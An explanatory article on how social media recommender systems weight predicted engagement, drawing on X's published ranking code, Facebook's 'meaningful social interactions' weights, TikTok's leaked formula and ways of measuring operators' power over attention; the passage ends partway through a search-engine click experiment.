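# Recommender systems and concentrated control over attention: how platform objectives are examined, tested and governed

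## How a feed decides what people see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large to browse. Recommender systems pick the products on a shop's home page and the films that a streaming service suggests. They also fill most of the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos at the centre of a social media app. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) reports that more than five billion social media users spend over two hours a day on content made by other users, and that TikTok alone receives about 34 million new videos a day. On the largest platforms, one system selects content for hundreds of millions of people or more.

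The system chooses what to show based on its objective, the quantity its designers build it to maximise. For most social media feeds, the objective is some mix of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A few firms, some with a single owner, set these objectives.

Amazon and Netflix had recommender systems by about 2000, but social media platforms made them central only in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Until 2016, Twitter showed users posts from the accounts they followed in roughly chronological order, newest first. Facebook was already ranking posts in 2010 with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined a score for how close the user was to the poster with a weight for the type of post, and favoured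 newer items. Engineers wrote the whole formula by hand. Machine learning later took over the predictions, which left people with fewer numbers to set.

### From the pool to the screen

Platforms follow much the same steps when a user opens the app. Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so a quick, rough selection first narrows the pool to a set of candidates. In 2023, Twitter selected about 1,500 posts per request from hundreds of millions. Facebook starts with a smaller pool when it ranks posts from friends, groups and pages the user already follows. Facebook (2021) put that pool at more than 1,000 posts per user per day. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, a lightweight model picks about 500 of them for full scoring.

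In May 2026, X, formerly Twitter, described how it searches for posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The system multiplies the user's list by each post's list, entry by entry, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this "two-tower" design as now standard.

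Next, a trained model estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate post. X's model produces fifteen such probabilities, including the chances that the user will like the post, reply to it, pause on it, report it or block its author. Meta has over 100 prediction models for the Facebook feed, including one that uses surveys to estimate whether a user will find a post worth their time. In Narayanan's account, all these models in essence predict a user's reaction to a post from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Past behaviour is the best guide, once there is enough of it. The predictions are still rough. Narayanan puts the share of recommended posts that users engage with below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. But across millions of people, slightly better predictions shift a great deal of attention.

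The system then combines each post's probabilities into a single score and sorts the posts by that score. Before scoring, X removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. After selection, it removes spam, deleted posts and violent material. The final order does not follow the scores exactly, because X lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, Facebook avoids showing several videos in a row, and both insert advertisements.

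### One score per post

The formula that X published is short:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum includes every action the model predicts. Each ranking weight determines how much one predicted action counts in an item's score. In the simplest case, the weights are the same for everyone, and only the probabilities differ from user to user.

Take two invented posts competing for the top of one person's feed, with the weight on a like fixed at 1.

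| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

With likes and replies both weighted at 1, post A ranks above post B, 0.11 to 0.07. Raising the reply weight to 10 puts B ahead, 0.34 to 0.20, even though the posts, the user and the model's predictions are the same. The order flips once a reply counts for more than three likes, because A's lead in predicted likes (0.06) is three times B's lead in predicted replies (0.02). The same thing happens wherever a well-liked post competes with a much-discussed one, so changing that one weight reorders feeds across the platform.

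Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight doubles every score. A large weight may still have little effect on a score if the action is unlikely. Weights can also be negative, as X's are for blocks, mutes and reports. Suppose B also has a 0.002 chance of being reported, and a report has a weight of −100. That lowers B's score by 0.20 to 0.14, so A ranks first again.

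Someone has to choose the weights, because the mathematics does not determine them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that business goals determine the weights on the large Chinese short-video platform they studied. Real ratios can be larger than the invented one. In 2018, Facebook gave one reshare the same weight as thirty likes.

### Why engagement became the usual objective

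A platform's owners may want advertising revenue, users who still come back next year, or a decent reputation. These goals don't help a computer decide which of 500 posts to show, because nobody can trace one such decision to its effect a year later. Engagement is easier to use because people react, or fail to react, within moments of seeing a post. It also produces a lot of data. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their reactions to more than half a million videos. Surveys and ratings yield far less, which YouTube researchers gave in 2016 as their reason for training on what people watched instead of on their thumbs up and down.

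Platforms also have a financial incentive to keep people in the app. Advertisers spent more than $200 billion on social media in 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. A paper on feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent the attention they can sell. The platform in Luo and colleagues' study also takes commissions on product sales and on gifts to live-streamers, and this income also depends on how much time people spend in the app.

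Engagement is only a proxy for what the firm wants, and a less accurate one for what the user wants. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which led to many clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, and few platform experiments run that long. The firm's interests can also conflict with the user's. *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) gives the example of a user who is likely to leave a service after meeting their perfect match, which makes perfect matches less valuable to the service.

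What people see also depends on which behaviours the ranking counts. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Narayanan welcomed the apparent lack of any prediction of whether a user would pause on a post, because people pause on things they would never choose to share. By May 2026, X's list of predicted actions included pausing, though how much this changes the feed depends on the weight pausing is given.

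Meta acknowledges that no single prediction measures value perfectly, and says this is why it combines so many. That is a sensible reason, but most of the predictions it lists are about what people will do in the app, and combining many proxies of the same kind may not remove any errors they share.

### How feeds and behaviour shape each other

Today's feed produces the data for tomorrow's. De Pasquale and colleagues write the loop as a pair of equations, which in simplified notation are:

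x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t))

b(t) = g(x(t), r(t))

Here x is the user's internal state, such as current interests, r is what the system recommends and b is what the user does. The recommendation affects both the user's current behaviour and their later state. The behaviour then becomes training data for the model, so earlier rankings influence the data. People can click only on what they see, so a missing click may reflect lack of interest or lack of exposure. Posts near the top get extra clicks because of their position. A post with some early likes tends to be shown more, which brings it more likes. Milano and colleagues make the related objection that treating recommendation as predicting preferences leaves out where those preferences came from and how easily they change.

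Luo and colleagues observed the loop in a randomized experiment on a Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform wanted to reduce late-night use, and 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a small constant to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one such video had appeared in their feed. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign.

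Luo and colleagues suggest that the system had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The boosted video supplied the missing data, and the system adjusted. Random assignment makes the rise hard to dispute, but the explanation is less certain. It rests on patterns in the platform's logs, such as related videos keeping a larger place in feeds after the boost ended, and it comes from one campaign on one platform. Still, an effect that lasts for weeks after the boost is about what one would expect from a system that retrains on its users' reactions.

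Creators also adapt. When X released ranking code in January 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) published a guide to gaining reach the same day. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) point out in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that most recommender systems optimize over a short horizon for one user at a time, although creators are independent actors with their own incentives and costs.

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, by Chen and colleagues, models attention as a reward for creators. A creator of ability θ who puts in effort e makes content of quality q = θe and ends up with u(X) − e, where X is the attention the content receives and u(X) is its value to the creator. If the algorithm gives each viewer their favourite topic and ignores quality, effort gains creators nothing, and in the September 2026 version of the paper quality then collapses. A platform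 that wants revenue therefore has to direct some attention to creators instead of selling it all to advertisers. The revenue-maximizing algorithm even shows some viewers content that is not worth their time, because the exposure motivates creators to make better content for other viewers. These results are theoretical and assume a monopoly platform that can reward quality directly. A real system rewards the actions in its formula, so a creator who knows that replies count heavily has a reason to write whatever gets replies.

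Evidence from real platforms is harder to interpret. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, gathered 193 million posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. The political share of these posts rose sharply after Facebook's 2018 ranking change because non-political posts declined. This is consistent with pages losing reach and posting less. But the data cover what pages published, not what feeds showed, and without a comparison group it is difficult to separate the effect of the ranking change from that of other events around 2018.

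### The objective, the model and the removal rules

Arguments about "the algorithm" often treat as one thing three parts that can change independently. The objective sets which actions count and by how much. The trained model estimates how likely those actions are. Content-removal rules determine what may be on the platform at all. In the two-post example, the reply weight changed but the model did not. Retraining the model on newer data would change the probabilities, and so the feed, even if every weight stayed the same. A ban on gore removes a post whatever its score. Training pushes the model towards accurate predictions, and an accurate prediction that someone will reply doesn't imply that replies are good. The push for engagement comes later, when the system multiplies the predicted probabilities by the weights and sorts the posts by score.

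Outsiders can learn only part of how a feed selects posts from its published code. In August 2026, X released the parameters that weight its signals, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. These weights show how much each signal counts, but not which posts the model predicts will score well, because that depends on learned parameters that no engineer wrote. Gregor Wiedemann similarly argues in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) that X's code reveals less than it seems to, now that a trained model controls the selection.

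Ranking and removal are hard to separate, because platforms also demote posts that they leave up. Meta predicts whether a post is problematic and uses that prediction, along with its others, to order the feed. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, posts must meet Recommendation Guidelines as well as the Community Standards to be recommended, so a post can stay on Facebook for followers to see without ever being suggested to anyone else. When Narayanan simulated demotion in a simple network, a 10% cut in the chance that a user saw a post barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures mean little outside the simulation. Still, demotion can affect a post's author almost as much as removal, and the author may never find out about it.

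Anyone who governs a feed's objective, or judges how well others govern it, must first find out what it is. They then need to establish how much power the operator holds, since a poor objective matters less where users can easily ignore the feed or leave. Next, they need to test how the feed affects people and their politics, and then look for something better to maximize. Adopting a better objective still requires somebody with the authority to set it, and rules that outsiders can check and enforce.

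## Finding out what a platform's system maximizes

No platform sets out its full objective in one place, so investigators have to combine evidence from several sources. Some comes from inside the company: code it publishes, explanations it writes for users, and internal documents that employees leak or courts release. The rest comes from observing what the system recommends, through test accounts that researchers run, viewing records that users donate, or browser extensions that log a feed as it loads. Published code can contain the exact formula, but it may be old or incomplete. Internal documents are the best evidence of why a firm chose an objective and what it learned afterwards, but outsiders see only a selection of them. Observation shows how the live system behaves, but it can't recover the formula's weights, because many different formulas would produce much the same feed.

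X is the natural place to start, because it has published its ranking code often enough for outsiders to compare versions.

### Twitter's weights in 2023

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to Social Media Today, Twitter said it was withholding its training data and "model weights". "Model weights" can mean either the ranking weights or the parameters a model learns in training. The learned parameters stayed private, and an anonymous coder told Robison (2023) that the release was "all hat and no cattle" without them.

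Twitter's main code set all the ranking weights to zero by default, but the GitHub user ernests, in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, traced the real values to a separate repository. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the highest and lowest weights as 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with and −369 for a report.

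By those numbers, a reply that the author engages with counts as much as 150 likes, and a report cancels 738 likes. But each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of that action. A 0.1% chance of a reply that the author engages with adds 0.075 to a post's score, as much as a 15% chance of a like. A 0.01% chance of a report subtracts 0.037, which offsets a 7% chance of a like. So the 2023 formula favoured posts likely to draw the user into an exchange with the author, and it had no term for whether the exchange was friendly. Authors would gain from answering angry replies until reports became likely too.

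People misread Twitter's code almost at once. Social Media Today reprinted a list of weights taken from the search code, which gave likes 30, retweets 20 and replies 1, nearly the reverse of the feed's real order. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, pointed out that readers were mistaking search code for the feed's ranking code. CSMaP also repeated a claim that one reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the figure ernests found. Both figures may have been right at the time, since Landian News reported that Twitter had replaced an earlier set of weights as outdated.

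### What X released in 2026

PPC Land (2026) reported that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The code appeared on 20 January. Its core component is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which X adapted from its sister company xAI's Grok-1. The transformer takes a user's recent history as input and outputs the probabilities for the weighted sum.

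X published the formula without its weights. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* notes that a reader could tell that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but not by how much. X said it had left the weights out "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Outsiders therefore learned less about the weights than they had in 2023. X also left out the trained model and training data. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, told Engadget that he could not reproduce the algorithm without the model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that such releases give a pretence of transparency while making real auditing impossible.

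The revision of 15 May changed 187 files, according to Bessi (2026), in *xAI*. X now supplied a single program that ran retrieval and ranking together. The weights were still secret, and the model released with the code was smaller than the live one, according to the newsletter helloai.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes X's 13 August release, which included working weights, the filters that limit a post's visibility, and the code X uses to train and run its model. X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations in place of real user data.

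| | March 2023 | 20 January 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | Yes, in a separate repository | No | No | Yes |
| Trained model | No | No | Smaller than the live one | Training code and scaled-down configurations |
| Training data | No | No | No | Synthetic only |

X did not keep to its four-week update schedule. Four updates were due between 20 January and mid-May, but the first major one came after 115 days. The August release took another 90. Updates then became much more frequent. Peter Mick, an X user who reviews every release, noted new values in late September, mid-October, early November and early December. By then, his *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* was comparing one week's code with the previous week's.

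### What the August weights mean

Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists all the August weights. The main ones compare with those from 2023 as follows.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | Not listed |
| Sharing by copied link | Not listed | 20 |
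| Negative feedback short of a report | −74 | −31.2 to −58.8, depending on the kind |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

On X, a reply was worth 27 likes in 2023 and is now worth 10. However, X adds 15 to the weight of a reply to an original post when the user and the author follow each other, which brings the weight to 20.

Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On 14 August X's engineers corrected this in a comment added to the code. They repeated that the weights apply to probabilities and explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. On those figures, predicted reports subtract less than half as much as predicted likes add on an average post. Each weight therefore reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is, and separating the two requires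 the average probability of every action on the list.

The same arithmetic applies to viewing time, whose weight was still secret in May. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the prediction that a user will pause on a post has a weight of zero, but each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004. If the model outputs plain seconds, a post that it expects a user to view for five seconds longer gains 0.02, the same as it would gain from a four-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of a like. Since most users like very few of the posts they see, viewing time may well change the ranking of more posts than likes do.

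After the sum, X multiplies the scores of some posts by 0.75: those from accounts the user doesn't follow, and replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. An author's second post in a batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. One post from a little-known author can move up to around fifteenth place. X had described the January system as free of hand-engineered features, which may be true of the model's inputs. But engineers still set by hand many of the numbers applied after the model has run, and these are as much a part of the objective as the weights are.

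### Watching the feed from outside

An investigator without the code can still create accounts, control what they do and record what the platform shows them. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos did this on Twitter in *More Accounts, Fewer Links* (2021). They ran eight automated accounts modelled on real users and compared each account's ranked timeline with its chronological one. About 51% of posts in the chronological timelines contained an outside link, against 18% in the ranked ones. Part of the gap may come from suggested posts by accounts the user didn't follow, which Twitter mixed into the ranked timeline. Twitter might also have penalized links, or posts with links might have attracted fewer of the reactions that counted toward ranking. X's August 2026 weights, which give opening a link 0.2, would tend to produce such a gap without any rule against links.

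Test accounts can also isolate one signal at a time. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* ran more than a hundred automated TikTok accounts, gave each a set of interests, and had them express those interests by lingering on videos and rewatching them. TikTok's feed adapted, so viewing time alone could steer it. But few people behave as consistently as these accounts, so a bot's feed is poor evidence of what a typical user sees.

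Data donation deals with that problem by using real people's records. European data protection law lets users demand a copy of their data, which they can pass on to researchers. For *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Karan Vombatkere and colleagues collected the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users, covering 9.2 million recommended videos. They estimated that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos shown to a user were chosen based on that user's earlier behaviour, such as likes and follows. The histories contain the videos TikTok showed but not the ones it passed over, so researchers can't compare each recommendation with its alternatives. People who volunteer their data may also differ from other users.

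A browser extension can record the feed as it loads and even run an experiment inside it. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation had more than 22,000 volunteers install an extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group. The "don't recommend channel" signal prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "not interested" prevented only 11%. These results suggest that the system's objective did not give much weight to stated dislikes. However, extensions rarely work inside phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling, and platforms can object to them. The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch closed a similar Instagram project in 2021 after what it described as a threat from Facebook.

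The feeds that X's users see are consistent with its ranking code. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026 found that X's ranking put engagement first, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The researchers examined the feeds of 715 American users, and 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) adds that posts that provoke anger gained visibility from reactions, especially replies. This is what one would expect from a formula that counts a reply as ten likes, but it doesn't show that anyone at X wanted an angrier feed.

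### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Platforms' own accounts of past changes show how a new objective can affect a service. Cristos Goodrow, who led the engineering of YouTube's recommendations, wrote on the company's blog in 2021 that views immediately fell 20% when YouTube switched its objective from clicks to watch time in 2012. YouTube accepted the loss, and John Doerr recounts in *Measure What Matters* (2018) that the company then set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

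Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, all at Google, explained how the system pursued watch time in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). They trained a model to separate videos that users clicked from videos that users saw and ignored. Each ignored video counted once, and each clicked video counted in proportion to how long the user watched. If YouTube shows a video N times and gets k clicks with watch times T₁ to Tₖ, the odds that the model learns are:

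odds = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

When clicks are rare, the number of showings without a click (N − k) is close to the total number of showings (N), so the odds are close to the average watch time per showing. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first gets 20 clicks and people watch for five minutes, so its odds are 100/980, or about 0.10. The second has a lurid thumbnail and gets 40 clicks, but people leave after a minute, so its odds are 40/960, or about 0.04. The second video therefore ranks higher by clicks but lower by watch time.

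The 20% figure comes from YouTube, and no published experiment supports it, though the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate it.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people, especially friends and family. He said this would be good for users' wellbeing and expected them to spend less time on the site. Documents that the former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 point to another motive. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that year that staff had been worried about a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

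The documents also contained the weights. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment or reshare earned thirty. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the two people were. Few people outside the company could have guessed from the phrase "meaningful social interactions" that a long, angry comment would count as much as thirty likes.

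Facebook's own researchers soon warned in an internal memo that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacks, and one party's team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, and nobody outside could check the estimate. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, replied that any algorithm risks promoting some objectionable material and that the company had staff working on the problem.

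The history of the angry-face reaction is better evidence, because Facebook changed a known weight and measured what followed. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus traced that history in the *Washington Post* in 2021. Facebook made every emoji reaction worth five likes in 2017, cut the angry face to four in 2018, and reduced it to zero in September 2020. After the last cut, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent material. Users' activity on Facebook held steady, so by the company's own measurements the old weight had contributed very little to it.

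Facebook did not always act on such results. In 2020 it stopped using the predicted spread of reshares to boost civic and health posts. But by then the company was treating meaningful social interactions, a proxy, as the goal. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other topics if that would materially reduce those interactions.

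### What is known of TikTok's objective

TikTok has published much less. In 2020 it told users that its feed draws on their interactions, video details such as captions and sounds, and device settings. It also said that finishing a long video counts for more than being in the same country as its maker. EU law now requires platforms to describe their main ranking parameters, but these descriptions rarely include numbers.

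The best document is a leak. In December 2021 Ben Smith of the *New York Times* described an internal paper, "TikTok Algo 101", which TikTok confirmed was authentic. It named the aim as more daily active users, and the two measures on the way there as retention, meaning whether users come back, and time spent. It also gave a simplified scoring formula, in which P is a probability, E an expected amount and V the value TikTok puts on each:

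score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

This is the same weighted sum that X uses, with viewing time as a separate term. It fits what the *Wall Street Journal* had found using automated accounts a few months earlier. The paper left out the values of V and warned that the real equation was much more complicated.

In October 2024, faulty redactions made parts of a Kentucky lawsuit against TikTok readable. According to NPR, the state cited internal documents to allege that TikTok had changed its ranking to show fewer people it considered unattractive. Nothing in the leaked formula suggests such a rule. The claim remains an allegation, supported by passages that the state selected.

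### When the code and the feed come apart

A company can run a different system from the one it publishes. In February 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter *Platformer* that Twitter engineers had boosted Elon Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after one of them drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. Insiders revealed the boost. Readers of a published formula could not detect a boost that engineers applied outside it. In July 2026, Musk promised to open X's whole codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until reviewers publish such a check, the public has only X's assurance that the two match.

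Even accurate code can omit the decisive setting. X now labels posts written to draw replies, and says in its description of the label that it will not count predicted replies when ranking those posts. Mick found nearly all the components for this enabled in the December code. The last setting isn't public, so he could only guess that the penalty was in effect.

Weights also change, usually without an announcement. Outsiders learned in 2021 that Facebook had begun cutting the weight on its angry-face reaction in 2018. X's frequent releases now make such changes visible, but they are still easy to misjudge. In Mick's figures, the penalty for "not interested" grew by 29%, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, while the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Since only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, the penalty fell relative to a like, from about 86 likes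 to about 79. The public code can also become outdated between releases. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X began to favour replies from people the user follows in mid-July, two months after the May version.

The learned model is the hardest part to examine. Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 release that data matter far more than code in such a model. Two models trained on the same data by different methods will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data by the same method. Thickstun told Engadget that as neural networks take over more of the selection, even X's own engineers become less able to see how it works.

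Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argues that Musk no longer needs to have his politics written into X's code, because a model that has learned that anger holds attention will favour populist and right-wing accounts on its own. The published weights don't show whether he is right. Testing his claim requires records of what large numbers of real users saw, which have been harder to get since 2023, when X ended almost all of the data access that outside researchers had relied on.

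## Measuring how much power the operator holds

Judgments of an operator's power usually start with the size of its audience. Meta reported that more than 3.5 billion people, over 40% of the world's population, used at least one of its apps each day in late 2025. The time people spend on these services is harder to establish because the companies rarely publish it. The market research firm eMarketer estimated it for American adults in 2023, counting only each service's users.

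| Service | Monthly users, by the company's own count | Minutes a day per US adult user, 2023 | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Over 3 billion | 30–35 | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of Meta's votes |
| Instagram | 3 billion | 30–35 | Mark Zuckerberg, through Meta |
| YouTube | Over 2 billion, logged in | 49 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes |
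| TikTok | Over 1 billion | 54 | Zhang Yiming, who founded the parent company ByteDance and reportedly holds most of its votes; a separate venture has run the US service since January 2026 |
| X | About 600 million | 30–35 | Elon Musk |

Mark Zuckerberg owns only about 13% of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. As a result, the other shareholders can't outvote him on anything, including what the feed should maximize.

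### What market share leaves out

Competition authorities usually gauge power by market share, a firm's portion of the sales, users or time in some market. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives several reasons why this works badly for platforms. Market share is a good guide to power only if customers don't readily switch, but opening an account on a rival service is free and takes a minute. A dormant account also counts for as much as a busy one. Price-based measures do no better, since users pay nothing and nobody knows what a competitive price for a feed would be.

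A simpler problem is that a share measures how many people are present, but is a poor guide to how far the operator can change what they do. If people open one app to read messages from friends and another to watch whatever comes next, the second operator can steer them much further, even if the audiences are the same size.

Total shares also don't show how many services each person uses. *Attention Oligopoly* (Prat and Valletti, 2021) shows why this matters with a model of targeted advertising. To stop a customer from hearing about a new rival, an established company has to outbid the rival for advertising space on every platform the customer uses. Suppose that keeping the customer unaware is worth 10 to the established company, and that the rival would earn 4 from being noticed. Blocking the rival on two platforms costs 8, so it is profitable, but a third platform raises the cost to 12,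 which is more than it is worth. If two of the three platforms merge and sell their space together, blocking becomes profitable again, and the customer ends up with less choice and higher prices.

The harm from a merger depends on how many people use both platforms. In the simplest version of the model, a customer who uses n platforms, including both merging ones, adds 1/(n(n − 1)) to the harm. Prat and Valletti applied this to a 2016 survey of American adults, in which 70.7% used Facebook, 19.3% Instagram and 17.3% Twitter. Of those surveyed, 9.4% used Facebook and Instagram but not Twitter, and 8.4% used all three. A merger of Facebook and Instagram then scores 9.4/2 + 8.4/6, or 6.1. Facebook with Twitter scores 4.9, and Instagram with Twitter scores 1.7. A regulator could not have distinguished the last two mergers from usage shares alone, because in both cases the overlap could be anything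 from zero to all of Twitter's 17.3%.

The model covers advertisements and the price of goods, and it treats the time people spend on each platform as fixed, so its scores don't apply directly to feeds. But counting person by person seems right for feeds too, because someone who gets all their news from one app depends on that app's ranking, however small the app's market share.

### Performative power

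Hardt and colleagues propose measuring the influence itself. Performative power is the largest average change in users' outcomes that the operator could cause by any action open to it:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

U is the set of users and F the set of actions the operator could take, such as deploying a different ranking. The outcome for user u is z(u) as things stand and z_f(u) if the operator takes action f. The function dist measures how far apart two outcomes are, E averages over chance, and sup (supremum) takes the largest effect over all actions in F.

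Suppose a platform with 1,000 users demotes posts on one topic. As a result, 300 users read about the topic for 6 minutes a day less, and the other 700 carry on as before. The average change is (300 × 6 + 700 × 0) / 1,000 = 1.8 minutes. The operator's power over reading on this topic is therefore at least 1.8 minutes per user per day. It could be higher, because another action, such as removing the topic altogether, might cut reading by more.

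The definition is usable because any single measured effect gives a lower bound on the operator's power, so nobody has to test every possible action. The measurement can come from an existing study. Hardt and colleagues used an earlier estimate that moving a search advertisement from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing, about 21% of the usual rate in the second slot. This gave them a lower bound on the search company's power over which advertisements people click, without having to define a market, model the competition or know what the company was maximizing.

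Because power is measured as a distance, one user's increase in reading does not cancel out another's decrease. If the demotion also led another 300 users to read 6 minutes more, perhaps because they went looking for the missing posts, total reading would be unchanged but power would be at least 3.6 minutes. An experiment can easily miss this because it compares group averages, in which gains and losses do cancel out. Experimental estimates of power therefore tend to be too low.

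An operator can also have power in this sense without being able to change behavior in the direction it intends. In the Chinese experiment, celebrity bedtime videos increased late-night use by 14.75%, although the platform wanted to reduce it. That increase is a sizeable lower bound on the platform's power over late-night use.

An operator can predict people better by learning more about them or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, and its power limits how much it can gain from pushing. Hardt and colleagues prove that an operator that only learns from past data, ignoring its own influence, has a prediction error at most 4LP higher than one that steers people. Here P is the operator's power and L is how fast its prediction error changes as people's behaviour shifts. Steering therefore gains the operator almost nothing when P is near zero, but may be worthwhile when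 P is large.

"Performative Power" also analyses competition in a simplified market where people adapt their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a firm's algorithm. A monopolist's power cannot exceed a multiple of the extra value its service offers over the next best option, and it is greatest when the firm can tailor decisions to each person. With two interchangeable firms, each one's power falls to zero. This result is the best theoretical case for leaving the matter to competition, but it assumes that people can switch immediately to whichever firm treats them better without losing anything. A social media user who switched would leave behind friends, followers and a feed tailored to their tastes.

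The measure gives no single figure for Meta's power, because an investigator has to choose the users, the outcome, the distance and the set of actions. A result in minutes cannot be compared with a result in clicks. A large figure also does not show that anyone has been harmed. Hardt and colleagues say this, and they see the measure as a way to flag situations that deserve a closer look.

### Moving a search result down one place

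*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) was the first field test of the definition, on search engines. Its question came from a European competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites in its results while showing its own in a prominent box, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Much of the argument was about how many clicks a site loses when Google moves it down the page.

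Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had no access to Google's algorithm, so they changed the page after it reached the user. They persuaded 85 people to install a browser extension that, at each search, hid the results for about 40 milliseconds and then showed them in a randomly chosen arrangement. One arrangement left the page unchanged, while others swapped two of the top three results or hid the advertisements and shopping boxes. The extension recorded the position of each click but not what the person had searched for. It logged 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. After cleaning, 45,625 remained, nearly all of them on Google.

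Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one, a loss of 44%. It lost more than half its clicks when moved down two places. Under the definition, Google's power over whether people click on that result is at least 0.19 clicks per search. Whichever result came first got the most clicks, but Google's own first choice got more clicks there than the substitutes did, so clicks depended on more than position.

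Shopping boxes and advertisements increased the losses. The extension could not add these, so the researchers compared pages that had them with pages where it had hidden them.

| Change to the page, for searches that normally show a shopping box | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Adding the box | 23% |
| Adding the box and advertisements | 44% |
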